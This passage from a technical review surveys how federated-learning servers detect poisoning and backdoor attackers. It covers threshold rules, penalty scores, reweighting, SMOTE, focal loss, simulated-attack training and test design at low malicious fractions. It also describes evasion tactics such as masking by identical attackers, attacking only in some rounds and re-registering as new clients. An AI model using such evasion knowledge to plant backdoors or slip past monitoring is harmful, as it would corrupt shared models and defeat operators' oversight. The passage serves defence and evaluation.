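Dou and colleagues write that detectors struggle especially when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together. A threshold based on the standard deviation has this weakness. Suppose 98 benign clients have the errors described above, a backdoor attacker has an error of 3, and a crude attacker has an error of 30. The crude attacker inflates the standard deviation, which raises the threshold to 7.1, so the server misses the backdoor attacker. If the server removes the crude attacker and recalculates the threshold, it falls to 1.6 and the server catches the backdoor attacker.

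The Grubbs test, a standard test for outliers, can be used in this way. It measures how many standard deviations the most extreme value is from the mean, removes the value if the distance exceeds a limit, and repeats. The limit increases with the number of clients. If the test is set to raise a false alarm in 5% of honest rounds, the limit is about 2.3 standard deviations with ten clients and 3.2 with 100.

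*An Adaptive Model Filtering Algorithm Based on Grubbs Test in Federated Learning* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adapts this idea in a defence called FedGaf. The server scores each client by its similarity to, or distance from, other clients in the round. It then removes every client whose score is more than $\gamma$ standard deviations from the mean in the suspicious direction, and repeats this until it finds no more. The paper sets $\gamma$ between 1.1 and 1.3, far below the limit in the Grubbs test.

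Yao and colleagues probably set the limit this low because they expected several attackers per round. They tested federations in which 33% or 49% of clients were malicious, so a typical round of ten clients had three to five attackers. If the attackers in such a round are identical, one can be at most 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, two at most 2.0, three 1.5 and four 1.2. The usual Grubbs limit of 2.3 would therefore miss even two identical attackers, because together they inflate the standard deviation.

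When attackers are rare, the low limit removes many honest clients. In an honest round of ten clients with normally distributed scores, a limit of 1.2 removes about 1.3 clients on average in the first pass. Each removal shrinks the standard deviation, which can push more honest clients over the limit. In a large honest round, repeated passes would remove about 78% of clients with a limit of 1.2, about 55% with a limit of 1.3, and only about 4% with a limit of 2. These are theoretical figures for a normal distribution, and FedGaf's real scores may be distributed differently.

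Yao and colleagues recommend a larger $\gamma$ when 5% to 10% of clients are malicious, so that the server keeps more benign updates, but they do not test those fractions. With ten clients per round and 1% malicious, fewer than one round in 200 contains two or more attackers. The ordinary Grubbs limit would suit such a federation better, since a second attacker would seldom be present to mask the first.

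The FedGaf results measure the model's accuracy, not how many clients the server flags correctly. On handwritten digits with non-IID data, FedGaf reached 94.5% under an attack with shifted labels, compared with 94.8% without attack or defence. When attackers chose labels at random, it reached 93.9%, while Multi-Krum fell to about 10%. With a third of clients malicious, only about one of the 75 training rounds would have had no attacker, so these results provide little evidence about such rounds.

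### Cutting at the largest gap

A server can also sort the scores and put the threshold in the largest gap between neighbours. Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *ASMR*, use this method to find hospitals that send harmful updates, whether through malice or faulty equipment. Let $a_i$ be client $i$'s average distance from all other clients, based on the angles between their models. Its outlier factor is

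$$\text{OF}_i = a_i \times \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{a_j}$$

where $n$ is the number of clients in the round. A client that is about as far from the others as they are from one another has a factor near 1. The server sorts the factors, finds the largest gap and excludes every client above it.

This rule doesn't require an estimate of the malicious fraction, and it isn't biased toward groups of similar size, as k-means is. If 98 honest clients have normally distributed scores, the highest is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the top two differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. Two attackers with similar scores four standard deviations above the average would usually stand out under this rule, but k-means would separate them only at about 6.5 standard deviations.

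Any set of unequal scores has a largest gap, so ASMR excludes at least one client in every round. In a round with no malicious clients, the largest gap is often just below the client with the most unusual data. It could also be just above the lowest score, in which case the server would exclude all but one client.

Konstantin and colleagues tested ASMR with ten clients on images of bowel cancer tissue. In the first setting, three clients malfunctioned in every round. In the second, four clients each malfunctioned with a probability of 75% per round. Multi-Krum and DnC always removed three clients, which was the correct number in the first setting. In that setting, Multi-Krum's final model was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than ASMR's when the faults were mixed. In the second setting, only ASMR remained robust to mixed faults. But all four clients behaved normally in only 0.4% of those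 rounds, so the experiment hardly tested ASMR without an attack. The clients also held similar data, which makes an honest outlier less likely.

The server could require a minimum gap before it excludes anyone. Han, Wu and colleagues, who developed the two-stage detector CustodianFL, write that existing defences can reduce accuracy even when no client is malicious. A minimum gap would address one cause of this, but the operator would have to choose its size, and ASMR was designed to avoid such settings.

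### Thresholds that become outdated during training

A server could reuse a threshold from earlier rounds instead of estimating one from ten or twenty scores, but honest scores change as the model improves. Yao and colleagues found that benign models pointed in less similar directions as accuracy rose, while the distances between them generally shrank. FedGaf therefore uses only angles at first, then combines them with distances once the shared model is more than 40% accurate.

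*DeMAC*, by Yang, Gu and He, instead waits until training has settled. It scores each client by the length of its last-layer gradient after its first pass through its data. Near the end of training, honest clients have little left to learn, so their gradients are short, while an attacker who is still teaching the model a backdoor needs longer ones. The server tracks how much validation accuracy changes between rounds and starts detection when the largest recent change falls below a set value. Yang and colleagues report that the scores also separate attackers from honest clients early in training, but waiting makes the difference clearer. The drawback is that the server does not filter updates until detection starts.

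Pooling scores from recent rounds gives a much steadier median and spread than a single round does. Twenty rounds of 20 clients, for example, give 400 scores. The server should still compare the newest scores with the older ones to detect whether the typical honest score has moved.

### Combining evidence from several rounds

None of these rules helps much when benign and malicious scores overlap. If the server sees the same client more than once, it can add up the evidence. For independent scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the log-odds that the client is malicious are

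$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d\,s_i - \frac{d^2}{2}\right)$$

The malicious fraction enters the calculation only once, while the evidence about a client grows with each observation. Averaging $n$ scores shrinks their standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so the distance between the classes grows from $d$ to $d\sqrt n$ standard deviations. With $d = 2$, four observations give a distance of 4. At 1% malicious, the threshold that minimizes total errors then misses about 20% of attackers instead of 90%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.08%. If a miss counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, four observations cut the miss rate from 56% to 8% and the number of benign clients flagged from 16 to 5 out of 990. Averaging reduces both errors, whereas moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

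Averaging a client's scores across rounds works better than counting how often the server flags the client. With a threshold of 1.00 in each round, a server that acts against clients flagged in at least three of four rounds would miss 12% of attackers and wrongly act against 1.4% of benign clients. A threshold on the average score with the same false-alarm rate would miss only 3.5% of attackers, because the average also reflects how far each score was from 1.00.

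The calculation assumes that a benign client's high scores are due to chance and will not recur. With non-IID data, a benign client with unusual data may score high every time. If half the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between clients, four observations would lower the miss rate only from 90% to 71%, and no number of observations could bring it below 58%. These figures also come from general theory. An operator can estimate the share of variance due to lasting differences by checking how strongly clients' scores in one round correlate with their scores in another.

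### How long four observations take

If the server samples $C$ of $N$ clients at random, a client needs $4N/C$ rounds on average to appear four times.

| Clients | Clients per round | Average rounds until a client has appeared four times |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 50 | 25 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 800 |
| 342,477 | 50 | about 27,400 |

A consortium of hospitals can collect the evidence almost immediately. In the federation of 1,000 clients, about 43% have appeared fewer than four times after 200 rounds, and about 390 rounds pass before 95% have appeared four times. In a federation the size of the Stack Overflow experiment, training would probably end before the server had enough evidence. Until it does, the server must either accept an attacker's updates or limit their influence another way, such as by capping their length. Where anyone can register, an attacker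 may also abandon a client with a bad record and return as a new one.

### DROP's penalty score

In DROP, the defence by Syros and colleagues, the server splits each round's updates into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. If a client is in that cluster, its penalty $\pi$ rises by a fixed amount $a$. Otherwise it falls by a fixed amount $r$, but never below zero:

$$\pi \leftarrow \begin{cases}\pi + a & \text{if the client is in the suspicious cluster}\\ \max(0,\ \pi - r) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

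The penalty cannot fall below zero, so an attacker cannot build up credit by behaving well at first. The server excludes clients with a nonzero penalty from the average and can permanently ban those whose penalty exceeds a limit.

Syros and colleagues introduced the penalty to handle rounds in which attackers outnumber benign clients, causing the server to discard the wrong cluster. They estimate from a bound that, when 40% of clients are malicious and the server samples 20 per round, this happens in about a third of rounds, well above the 13% calculated earlier.

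How well the penalty works depends on how often the server suspects each kind of client. A client's penalty tends to rise if the client lands in the suspicious cluster in more than $r/(a+r)$ of its appearances, and to return to zero if it lands there less often. With equal steps up and down, this threshold is 50%. An honest client suspected 10% of the time would then have a positive penalty about 11% of the time. One suspected 45% of the time, which is plausible if the algorithm splits honest rounds nearly in half, would have a positive penalty about 82% of the time. DROP risks this because it always forms two clusters. It merges the pair of clusters with the smallest value of $\frac{N_1N_2}{N_1+N_2}D^2$, the same quantity that makes k-means prefer groups of similar size.

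In tests with IID data and no attack, DROPlet, a version that uses only the clusters and penalties, had an accuracy of 87.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.6% for plain averaging. With 20% of clients malicious and a data poisoning rate of 2.5%, it cut a backdoor's success rate from 96.6% to 0.1%. At a poisoning rate of 1.25%, the backdoor still worked 91.3% of the time. On handwritten characters at the 1.25% rate, the backdoor's success rate was 1.5% with IID data but 86% to 93% with non-IID data. The penalty adds up the results of the clustering, so it cannot help much if the clusters carry almost no information about which clients are malicious.

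The full version of DROP handled the 1.25% attack on IID CIFAR-10 by retraining a clean copy of the model on artificial data. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1.3%, but accuracy fell to 76%. Syros and colleagues tested only federations with 20% or 40% malicious clients. Penalties accumulated quickly in their CIFAR-10 federation because half of the 50 clients took part in each round.

### Comparing a client with its own past

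FLDetector and a later method, FLANDERS, use history to predict what each client should send. FLDetector starts from the client's previous update $g_i^{t-1}$ and adjusts it for the change in the shared model $w$ since then:

$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

The server uses the same matrix $H^t$ for every client to estimate how gradients change when the model changes. It scales each client's prediction errors relative to the other clients' errors, then averages them over recent rounds.

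FLANDERS, from Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, predicts all the clients together. The server puts their models side by side as the columns of a matrix $\Theta_t$ and forecasts the next matrix from the previous one:

$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$$

Here $A$ describes how parameters influence one another, and $B$ describes how clients influence one another. The server fits both matrices to recent rounds, using a sample of 500 parameters to keep the calculation manageable. A client's score is the squared distance between its model and the forecast. Before fitting the matrices again, the server replaces the columns of flagged clients so that poisoned models do not affect later forecasts. FLANDERS uses past rounds to improve each forecast, but unlike FLDetector it does not average scores over time, so evidence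 against a client does not accumulate.

Gabrielli and colleagues compared FLANDERS with FLDetector using 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, all taking part in every round. FLANDERS had perfect precision and recall against three of the four attacks on all four image data sets. Against the fourth attack, its precision and recall were both 100% on one data set, 58% on another and 13% on the other two, where it did worse than picking clients at random. FLDetector's precision and recall were between 18% and 22% throughout, about the same as picking at random.

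The experiment chose a new random set of attackers in every round, so every client was malicious about equally often over time. A score averaged over 20 rounds therefore could not identify the current attackers. An operator cannot infer from this result how FLDetector performs against a fixed set of attackers. Jia and colleagues tested fixed attackers and attribute FLDetector's errors in those tests to non-IID data. Both methods assume that honest clients are easier to predict than attackers, but the reversed labels in those tests contradict this.

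The experiments on FLANDERS do not test its threshold either. Gabrielli and colleagues told both methods how many attackers there were, and each removed exactly that many clients, so precision always equalled recall. For the same reason, FLANDERS would remove nobody when there were no attackers, so their test without an attack could not reveal false alarms. A server that doesn't know the number of attackers would still need one of the threshold rules above.

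FLANDERS also needs clients to return often. If a client did not take part in the previous round, the server has no forecast for it and instead uses the client's distance from the current shared model. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method similar to Multi-Krum in a federation of thousands or millions of devices. They recommend it mainly for groups of tens to hundreds of organisations.

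### Clients that attack only sometimes

Averaging over rounds assumes that an attacker attacks every time. In the example with $d = 2$ and 1% malicious clients, four observations gave a miss rate of 20%. If the client attacks in only two of the four rounds, the miss rate rises to 87%. If it attacks in only one, the miss rate is 98%, compared with 90% if the server judged the attacking round alone. Attacking less often also limits the harm from an untargeted attack, but it limits the harm from a backdoor less, because a backdoor can survive rounds in which the attacker does nothing.

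A penalty score can account for clients that attack only some of the time by using a larger penalty than reward. Suppose the server suspects a client 84% of the time when it attacks and 16% of the time when it behaves honestly. It will then suspect a client that attacks in half its appearances 50% of the time. If the penalty and reward steps are equal, that client's penalty does not tend to rise. If the penalty step is twice the reward, penalties tend to grow for any client suspected more than 33% of the time, so this client's penalty grows while a typical honest client's still returns to zero. But an honest client with unusual data, whom the server suspects 40% of the time, would also accumulate a penalty.

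The server can also keep a high single-round threshold alongside the cumulative one, so that one extreme update excludes a client for that round. False alarms from the two tests add up. The single-round test should not lead to a permanent ban, because with a false-alarm rate of 1% per round, a hospital that takes part in 100 rounds has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if its scores are independent.

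## Reweighting and resampling the detector's training data

An operator can train the detector so that the few malicious examples count for more, instead of moving its threshold after training. In a simple probability model, the two methods have the same effect. In a neural network that fits its training data perfectly, the effect of the extra weight may fade during training. Extra weight also adds no information about attacks missing from the training data, so some servers simulate attacks to produce more examples, and others train the detector only on benign updates.

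### Weighting the loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all labelled examples. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss $\ell_i$ by a weight that depends on its class $y_i$. The usual choice is inverse-frequency weights:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{y_i}\,\ell_i, \qquad w_k = \frac{N}{K\,n_k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $K$ the number of classes and $n_k$ the number of examples in class $k$. With 10 malicious examples among 1,000, each malicious example has a weight of 50 and each benign one about 0.5. One malicious example then counts as much as 99 benign ones, so the two classes contribute equally to the total.

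To see what this does to the detector's output, take all clients with the same features and suppose a share $P$ of them is malicious. If a malicious example counts $w$ times as much as a benign one and the detector outputs the probability $q$, the average log loss is

$$-wP\ln q-(1-P)\ln(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the output that minimises it:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{P}{1-P} + \ln w$$

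Every client's log-odds rise by $\ln w$, so the ranking of clients stays the same. Flagging clients whose output exceeds 50% now means flagging those whose true probability of being malicious exceeds $1/(1+w)$. The cost rule gives the same cutoff when a miss is $w$ times as bad as a false alarm.

Inverse-frequency weights therefore set the cost ratio to 99 in this example, regardless of how harmful the operator considers a miss. When benign and malicious scores are two standard deviations apart, these weights have the same effect as lowering the threshold from 3.30 to 1.00. An operator who can estimate the harm from a miss should use that estimate to choose the weight.

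If the operator mistakenly applies both corrections, weighting malicious examples by 99 and lowering the cutoff from 50% to 1%, the threshold falls to −1.30 and the server flags about 90% of honest clients.

### When weights and thresholds give different detectors

The derivation assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities. A model too simple to do so will make errors, and the weights influence where. Suppose some attackers send unusually long updates and others send updates in an unusual direction. A detector with a straight boundary may not be able to separate both groups from the honest clients. Moving the threshold shifts that boundary without turning it, while reweighting can also change its angle. Changing the angle may make the detector better or worse, so the operator has to compare both methods on fresh examples.

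Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, also breaks the equivalence. Giving malicious examples a weight of 99 and leaving benign ones at 1 almost doubles the total loss, so the penalty has about half as much relative effect. Inverse-frequency weights avoid this because they average 1 over the training set, but changing the weights can still shift a penalised model's boundary.

The largest difference arises in neural networks that classify every training example correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings, ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training but almost none after 1,000 passes through the data.

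On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness and so raises their agreement. Even so, changing the weights apparently mattered no more than changing the starting point. The effect of weighting also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

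A small example shows why. Take one benign score $x_0$ and one malicious score $x_1$, with a boundary $t$ between them. If the detector's output changes with steepness $a$, an exponential loss (which closely resembles log loss for well-classified examples) is

$$w\,e^{-a(x_1-t)} + e^{-a(t-x_0)}$$

The boundary that minimises it is

$$t = \frac{x_0+x_1}{2} - \frac{\ln w}{2a}$$

Once a network separates its training examples, it can keep reducing the loss by increasing $a$. With $w = 99$, the weight moves the boundary by 2.3 when $a$ is 1, but by only 0.023 when $a$ is 100. As $a$ grows, the boundary approaches the point halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes, regardless of the weights.

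In the experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, presumably because it limits this growth. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also restored some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton could not explain exactly how. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore it. Byrd and Lipton objected that an operator using regularisation would have to tune it for the weights to work as intended.

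Later theory supports this account for simple models. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, weights change how fast training approaches the final boundary but not the boundary itself. The paper's bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ training steps, so the bound at a thousand steps takes until a million steps to halve. A detector that stops training early may therefore still show the effect of its weights, by an amount that depends on when it stopped. If no boundary separates the classes, the weights have a lasting effect, much like a change in the intercept.

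*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) still describes L2 regularisation and batch normalisation as partial remedies whose effect depends on settings unrelated to the weights. None of this work used client updates, but it is relevant to any neural detector with far more parameters than malicious examples. If such a detector makes no errors on its training set, its operator should set the threshold after training, on held-out labelled updates.

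### Copying and interpolating malicious examples

Oversampling repeats malicious examples until the classes are balanced. Using each one 99 times has the same effect on the total loss as giving it a weight of 99, so oversampling has the same limits as reweighting. Undersampling discards benign examples instead. Unlike oversampling, it can change the final boundary of a network that separates its training data, because it can remove the benign examples nearest the boundary. But those examples may come from honest clients with unusual data, and the detector will probably raise more false alarms if it isn't trained on them.

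Neither method makes up for the shortage of malicious examples. With 10 malicious and 990 benign examples, the server can estimate the distance between the two class averages about as precisely as it could with 20 of each. Repeating the ten malicious examples doesn't improve that estimate, and discarding all but ten of the benign examples makes it worse.

SMOTE, short for synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates new examples by interpolation. It picks a malicious example $x_i$, chooses another one $x_j$ among its nearest malicious neighbours, and places a new point at random on the line between them:

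$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + u\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

Interpolated points fill the gaps between known attacks but never lie beyond them. This can smooth the detector's boundary if attacks of one kind form a continuous group. When there are only a handful of known examples, almost any two can be neighbours, and the new points have about two thirds of the variance of the real ones. The detector then learns a pattern of malicious behaviour that is more uniform than the real one. If the two examples come from different kinds of attack, the point between them may resemble an update that no attacker would send but an honest client might.

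SMOTE can do little with very few examples, as a study of network traffic shows. In *Privacy-preserving intrusion detection in IoT smart homes*, Abdelhady, Hussein and Gad (2026) trained a federated model to sort traffic into benign and seven kinds of attack. This is not a test of poisoning detection, because the model classifies network records and the study assumes that all clients are honest. SMOTE raised the share of injection attacks from 0.05% of the records to 12%, but the model still caught only 6 of the 30 injection examples in the test set, and about nine in ten of its injection alarms were wrong. Its F1 score for injection, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.13.

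In a second set of experiments, Abdelhady and colleagues kept all the real examples of rare attacks and limited only the common classes. The F1 score for injection attacks rose to 0.79 with SMOTE and 0.62 without it, so SMOTE helped when there were enough real examples. Most of the improvement seems to have come from changes other than SMOTE. Besides keeping all the rare examples, the second set grouped consecutive records of the same class, which a live system could not do because it doesn't know the classes in advance.

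When the same study divided the data at random among 50 devices, almost none had any examples of the two rarest attacks. SMOTE ran separately on each device, so it had nothing to interpolate. The model detected neither attack, with F1 scores of zero, although its overall accuracy was 93.6%.

### Focal loss

Focal loss reduces the influence of examples that the detector already classifies well, instead of assigning one weight to each class. If $p_t$ is the probability that the detector gives to the correct label, the loss is

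$$-(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\ln p_t$$

With $\gamma = 0$, focal loss is ordinary log loss. With the common choice $\gamma = 2$, an example with $p_t = 0.9$ keeps 1% of its ordinary loss, while one with $p_t = 0.1$ keeps 81%. Suppose a detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for each of 990 benign examples and 0.1 for each of 10 malicious ones. The benign examples account for 30% of the total ordinary loss but less than 0.01% of the focal loss, so training concentrates on the malicious ones.

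Focal loss also gives more weight to honest clients with unusual data and to mislabeled examples, since those are hard to classify too. If the model can represent the true probabilities, focal loss without class weights does not correct the boundary. Its formula treats both classes alike, so a client that is equally likely to be malicious or benign still gets an output of 50%, and the detector in the running example would still miss 90% of attackers.

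The other outputs are no longer accurate probabilities. With $\gamma = 2$, a client whose true probability of being malicious is 1% gets an output of about 15%. An operator who had weighed false alarms against missed attackers and set the cutoff at 5% would flag that client by mistake. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in tests on client updates. A server that uses focal loss has to convert the outputs back into probabilities or choose its cutoff on separate labelled updates.

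### Smoothed weights and a floor for benign examples

Very large weights let a few examples dominate training, especially if some of their labels are wrong. To limit this, Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, takes the square root of the inverse-frequency weights when training a detector of abuse on a language-model service. An attack 10,000 times rarer than benign use then gets only about 100 times the weight. The detector classifies simulated user sessions, not client updates, as benign or as one of eight kinds of attack.

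Lee also sets a minimum weight for benign sessions, equal to the weight of the rarest attack. With plain inverse-frequency weights, benign sessions count for so little that the model stops learning the limits of normal behaviour and flags anything unusual. The table uses Lee's example, in which 1.5% of sessions are malicious. The last column, calculated from those figures, gives the malicious examples' share of the total weight.

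| Weighting | Benign weight | Most common attack | Rarest attack | Malicious share of total weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Inverse frequency | 0.11 | 27.1 | 158.7 | 89% |
| With benign floor | 158.7 | 27.1 | 158.7 | 0.6% |
| With floor and square root | 12.6 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 0.9% |

The floor more than cancels the correction between benign and malicious sessions, because malicious sessions end up with less than their original 1.5% of the total weight. The weights still correct for imbalance among the attack types, giving rare attacks more influence relative to common ones. In a detector with only two classes, the same floor would give every session equal weight, so there would be no correction.

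Lee's results are consistent with this. The model ranked jailbreaks (attempts to get around the service's safety rules) well, but it almost never labeled anything a jailbreak when it picked the most probable class. Tuning a separate threshold for each class and setting a high minimum probability for the benign label raised the average F1 score over all classes from 0.295 to 0.489. The weights had made training more stable but had not solved the threshold problem.

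For a poisoning detector with two classes, a limit on the ratio between the weights is more useful than Lee's floor. Taking the square root of a 99-to-1 ratio, for example, reduces it to about 10 to 1. Lee calls the floor a heuristic, and its purpose still applies here even if its exact value does not. Without a limit, a server that treats its own past detections as labels could give its false alarms 99 times the weight of ordinary benign updates.

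### Simulating a balanced training set

A server can get more malicious examples by simulating attacks itself. This adds information that copying and interpolation cannot, because each simulated attacker trains a new model and sends a new update. Götz and colleagues trained their detector, Sibai, on 520 simulated federations, each with 11 benign and 9 malicious models. Each simulation had its own random seed and division of the data.

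The attackers used one of five methods. Four plant a backdoor using a patch of coloured pixels, faint noise over the whole image, a naturally occurring feature such as a striped background, or rare images with false labels, such as aircraft of one airline labelled as trucks. The fifth gives images random wrong labels to lower overall accuracy. The training examples also varied in how much data the attackers poisoned, how much the data differed between clients, and whether the attackers tried to keep their models close to benign ones.

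*Supplementary Material for Sibai* explains that the developers removed malicious models whose backdoor worked on less than 45% of triggered images, leaving 5,720 benign and 4,145 malicious models. They reasoned that such weak models lack the typical traces of poisoning and are unlikely to affect the shared model much. But this also removed the malicious models that probably looked most like benign ones, so the two classes were further apart in the training data than among the models a server receives. Most of the removed models came from the attack with rare images. In one set of 45 models from that attack, only 13 remained.

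Sibai divides each model into slices, compresses each slice with principal component analysis, and adds its distance and angle from the same slice of the shared model. Twin networks with the same parameters convert these features into lists of 512 numbers. They train on triplets, each with a shared model $g$, a benign client's model $b$ and a malicious one $m$. In its usual form, the triplet loss is

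$$\max\left(0,\ D(g,b) - D(g,m) + \mu\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two of those lists and $\mu$ is a required margin. The loss is zero once the malicious model is further from the shared model than the benign one is by at least $\mu$. Every triplet contains one model of each class, so this stage would be balanced even if the simulations had produced few malicious models, though it would then reuse the same few. A small decision network afterwards learns how large a distance should count as malicious.

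Götz and colleagues report that Sibai outperformed eight recent defences. In the supplementary tests, it flagged no honest clients and caught all nine attackers when they poisoned half their data, even if they tried to stay close to benign models. When they poisoned less data, it missed up to three of the nine in some tests. The missed attackers seldom established a backdoor, but in one test accuracy on normal images fell by about nine percentage points.

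These tests had about the same malicious fraction as the training set. At 1% malicious, the decision network's usual cutoff would be too low if false alarms and misses are equally bad. The perfect precision is also weak evidence of a low enough false-alarm rate. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag none of 11 honest clients about 90% of the time, but it would flag about ten of 990 honest clients, as many as there are attackers in the running example. The tests against attackers who imitated benign models all used one random seed, so they probably checked mostly the same honest clients each time.

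The supplementary tests also used the training set's five attack methods, but in new federations. They show that Sibai can recognise familiar attacks among new clients, but they don't test it on unfamiliar attacks. An operator could keep the balanced training set, which provides many examples of each attack, and correct the threshold for the expected fraction of malicious clients. To find out whether the detector recognises unfamiliar attacks, the operator could leave one attack method out of training and test the detector on it.

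SABRE-FL, Khan and colleagues' defence for prompt learning, shows that a detector trained on simulated examples can sometimes work on different data. Its detector was trained on clean and triggered versions of general object photographs, then worked on flowers, pets, textures, aircraft and food. With 25% of clients malicious, it lowered the backdoor's success rate on aircraft from 93.9% to 7.6%. With 32 clients instead of the default number, the rate under the defence was still 24.7%. The triggers in training and testing came from the same kind of attack, so the result doesn't show whether the detector works on unfamiliar attacks.

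### Learning from benign updates alone

A one-class detector avoids the ratio between the classes by learning only from benign examples. The one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of them and treats anything outside as abnormal. In its standard form, it minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i$$

Here $v$ and $\rho$ define the boundary, $n$ is the number of benign examples, and $\xi_i$ measures how far example $i$ lies outside the boundary. The setting $\nu$ caps the share of training examples outside the boundary. The operator therefore chooses roughly how many benign examples to reject, regardless of the number of attackers.

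Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, built such a detector with a public data set. The server first trains a reference model on part of the public data. It records the model's internal activations for each input, along with the input itself and the output, and trains the one-class machine on these records. When a client sends its model, the server runs the remaining public data through it and calculates the share $h_i$ of records that the machine considers abnormal. It rejects the client if

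$$h_i > h_{\text{test}} + \alpha\,\lvert h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}}\rvert$$

where $h_{\text{train}}$ and $h_{\text{test}}$ are the reference model's own abnormal shares on the two parts of the public data, and $\alpha$ was 1 in the experiments. Unlike the threshold based on the round's mean error, this one depends only on public data, so it stays the same whether a round contains one attacker or none.

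In a test on recognising physical activities from sensor data, the threshold was 30%. The honest clients scored between 10% and 23.5%, and the malicious client scored at least 81% with every attack. On heart recordings, the threshold was 25% and the honest clients scored up to 22.1%. The malicious client's lowest score was 47.7%, when it swapped the labels of two classes. The detector made no errors, but each federation had only three clients, one of them malicious.

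The training records all come from a single reference model, so they show how activations vary between inputs but not how much they vary between honest clients' models. The margin in the threshold has the same weakness, since it comes from comparing two parts of the public data. In the test, each honest client had 40% to 50% fewer examples of some class than the others, and one scored within three percentage points of the threshold. A hospital with more unusual patients might well exceed it. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs stable, representative public data and may miss small amounts of poison.

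A one-class detector also learns nothing about what attacks look like. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and an attack shifts only one of them, by four standard deviations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector that tests only that feature misses about 5% of attackers. One that measures only the total squared distance from normal behaviour misses about 42% with 10 features and nearly 90% with 100. One-class training is therefore most useful when the server has a few informative features, or when it is likely to face attacks that it cannot simulate.

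### Evidence at low malicious fractions

None of these studies measures how well its method detects malicious clients when they make up 5% or less of a federation. The studies with shares that low used other kinds of data.

| Method | Test data | Malicious or rare share |
|---|---|---|
| Sibai, balanced simulation | Client models | 45% |
| One-class support vector machine, Raza and colleagues | Client models | 33% |
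| SABRE-FL, simulated triggers | Embeddings from clients | 25% by default |
| Smoothed weights with a benign floor, Lee | Simulated user sessions | About 1.5% |
| SMOTE, Abdelhady and colleagues | Network traffic | 0.05% for injection attacks |

The gap would be fairly easy to close for Sibai. The software that simulated its training federations could also produce federations of 19 benign models and one malicious model, a malicious share of 5%, and the developers could test the existing detector on them without retraining it. Sibai took about five seconds to check 20 models. If the time grows in proportion to the number of clients, checking a round of 5,000 would take about 22 minutes.

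## Testing a detector at realistic malicious fractions

A single simulated run of a federation with 1% malicious clients contains so few attackers that it gives almost no information about the miss rate. A useful test compares several malicious fractions with all other settings fixed, and repeats the runs at small fractions many times.

### A test procedure

The test should start from a fixed set of honest clients and add attackers to it. Many experiments instead keep the total fixed and turn honest clients into attackers, so a federation of 100 has 99 honest clients at 1% malicious but only 60 at 40%. The false-alarm rate may then change just because some clients with unusual data are no longer among the honest ones. With $B$ honest clients, a malicious fraction of $\rho$ requires

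$$m = \frac{\rho B}{1-\rho}$$

attackers. For 198 honest clients, that means 2 attackers at 1%, 10 at 5%, 22 at 10%, 50 at 20% and 132 at 40%. The run with no attackers matters as much as the others, because it is the only one in which every flag is a mistake. Adding attackers also enlarges the federation, from 198 clients to 330. If the detector depends on the size of the round, an extra run with 330 honest clients and no attackers shows how much of any change comes from size alone.

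The attack method, the amount of poisoned data per attacker and the training settings should stay the same at every malicious fraction. It helps to nest the attackers, so that the 2 clients that attack at 1% are among the 10 that attack at 5%. The tester should choose the threshold rule before the test and never adjust it to the number of attackers. A rule such as "three deviations above the median" can still give a different threshold in each round.

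A missed attacker changes the shared model, which changes the honest clients' next updates. The tester can separate this effect from the detector's own behaviour with two tests. The first runs the detector on stored honest updates from a clean training run, mixed with different numbers of malicious updates computed from the same models. The second lets the detector decide which updates enter training. A detector that learns from labelled examples also needs to be tested with different malicious fractions in its training set. If such a detector scores each client separately against a fixed threshold, changing only the number of attackers in the first test should not change its false positive or false negative rate, except by chance.

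When the server samples clients, an evaluation should report results separately for each number of attackers in a round. With 1% of a large population malicious and 20 clients per round, an attacker is the only one in its round about 83% of the time. Rounds with zero, one or two attackers therefore make up nearly all rounds. Results for these rounds also apply to populations with 0.1% malicious clients, which would take a lot of computation to simulate in full.

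### How many attackers the evidence needs

Suppose a detector catches all 20 attackers in a test. If its true miss rate is $\mu$ and the attackers are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-\mu)^{20}$. The largest miss rate that still gives the result a 5% chance is

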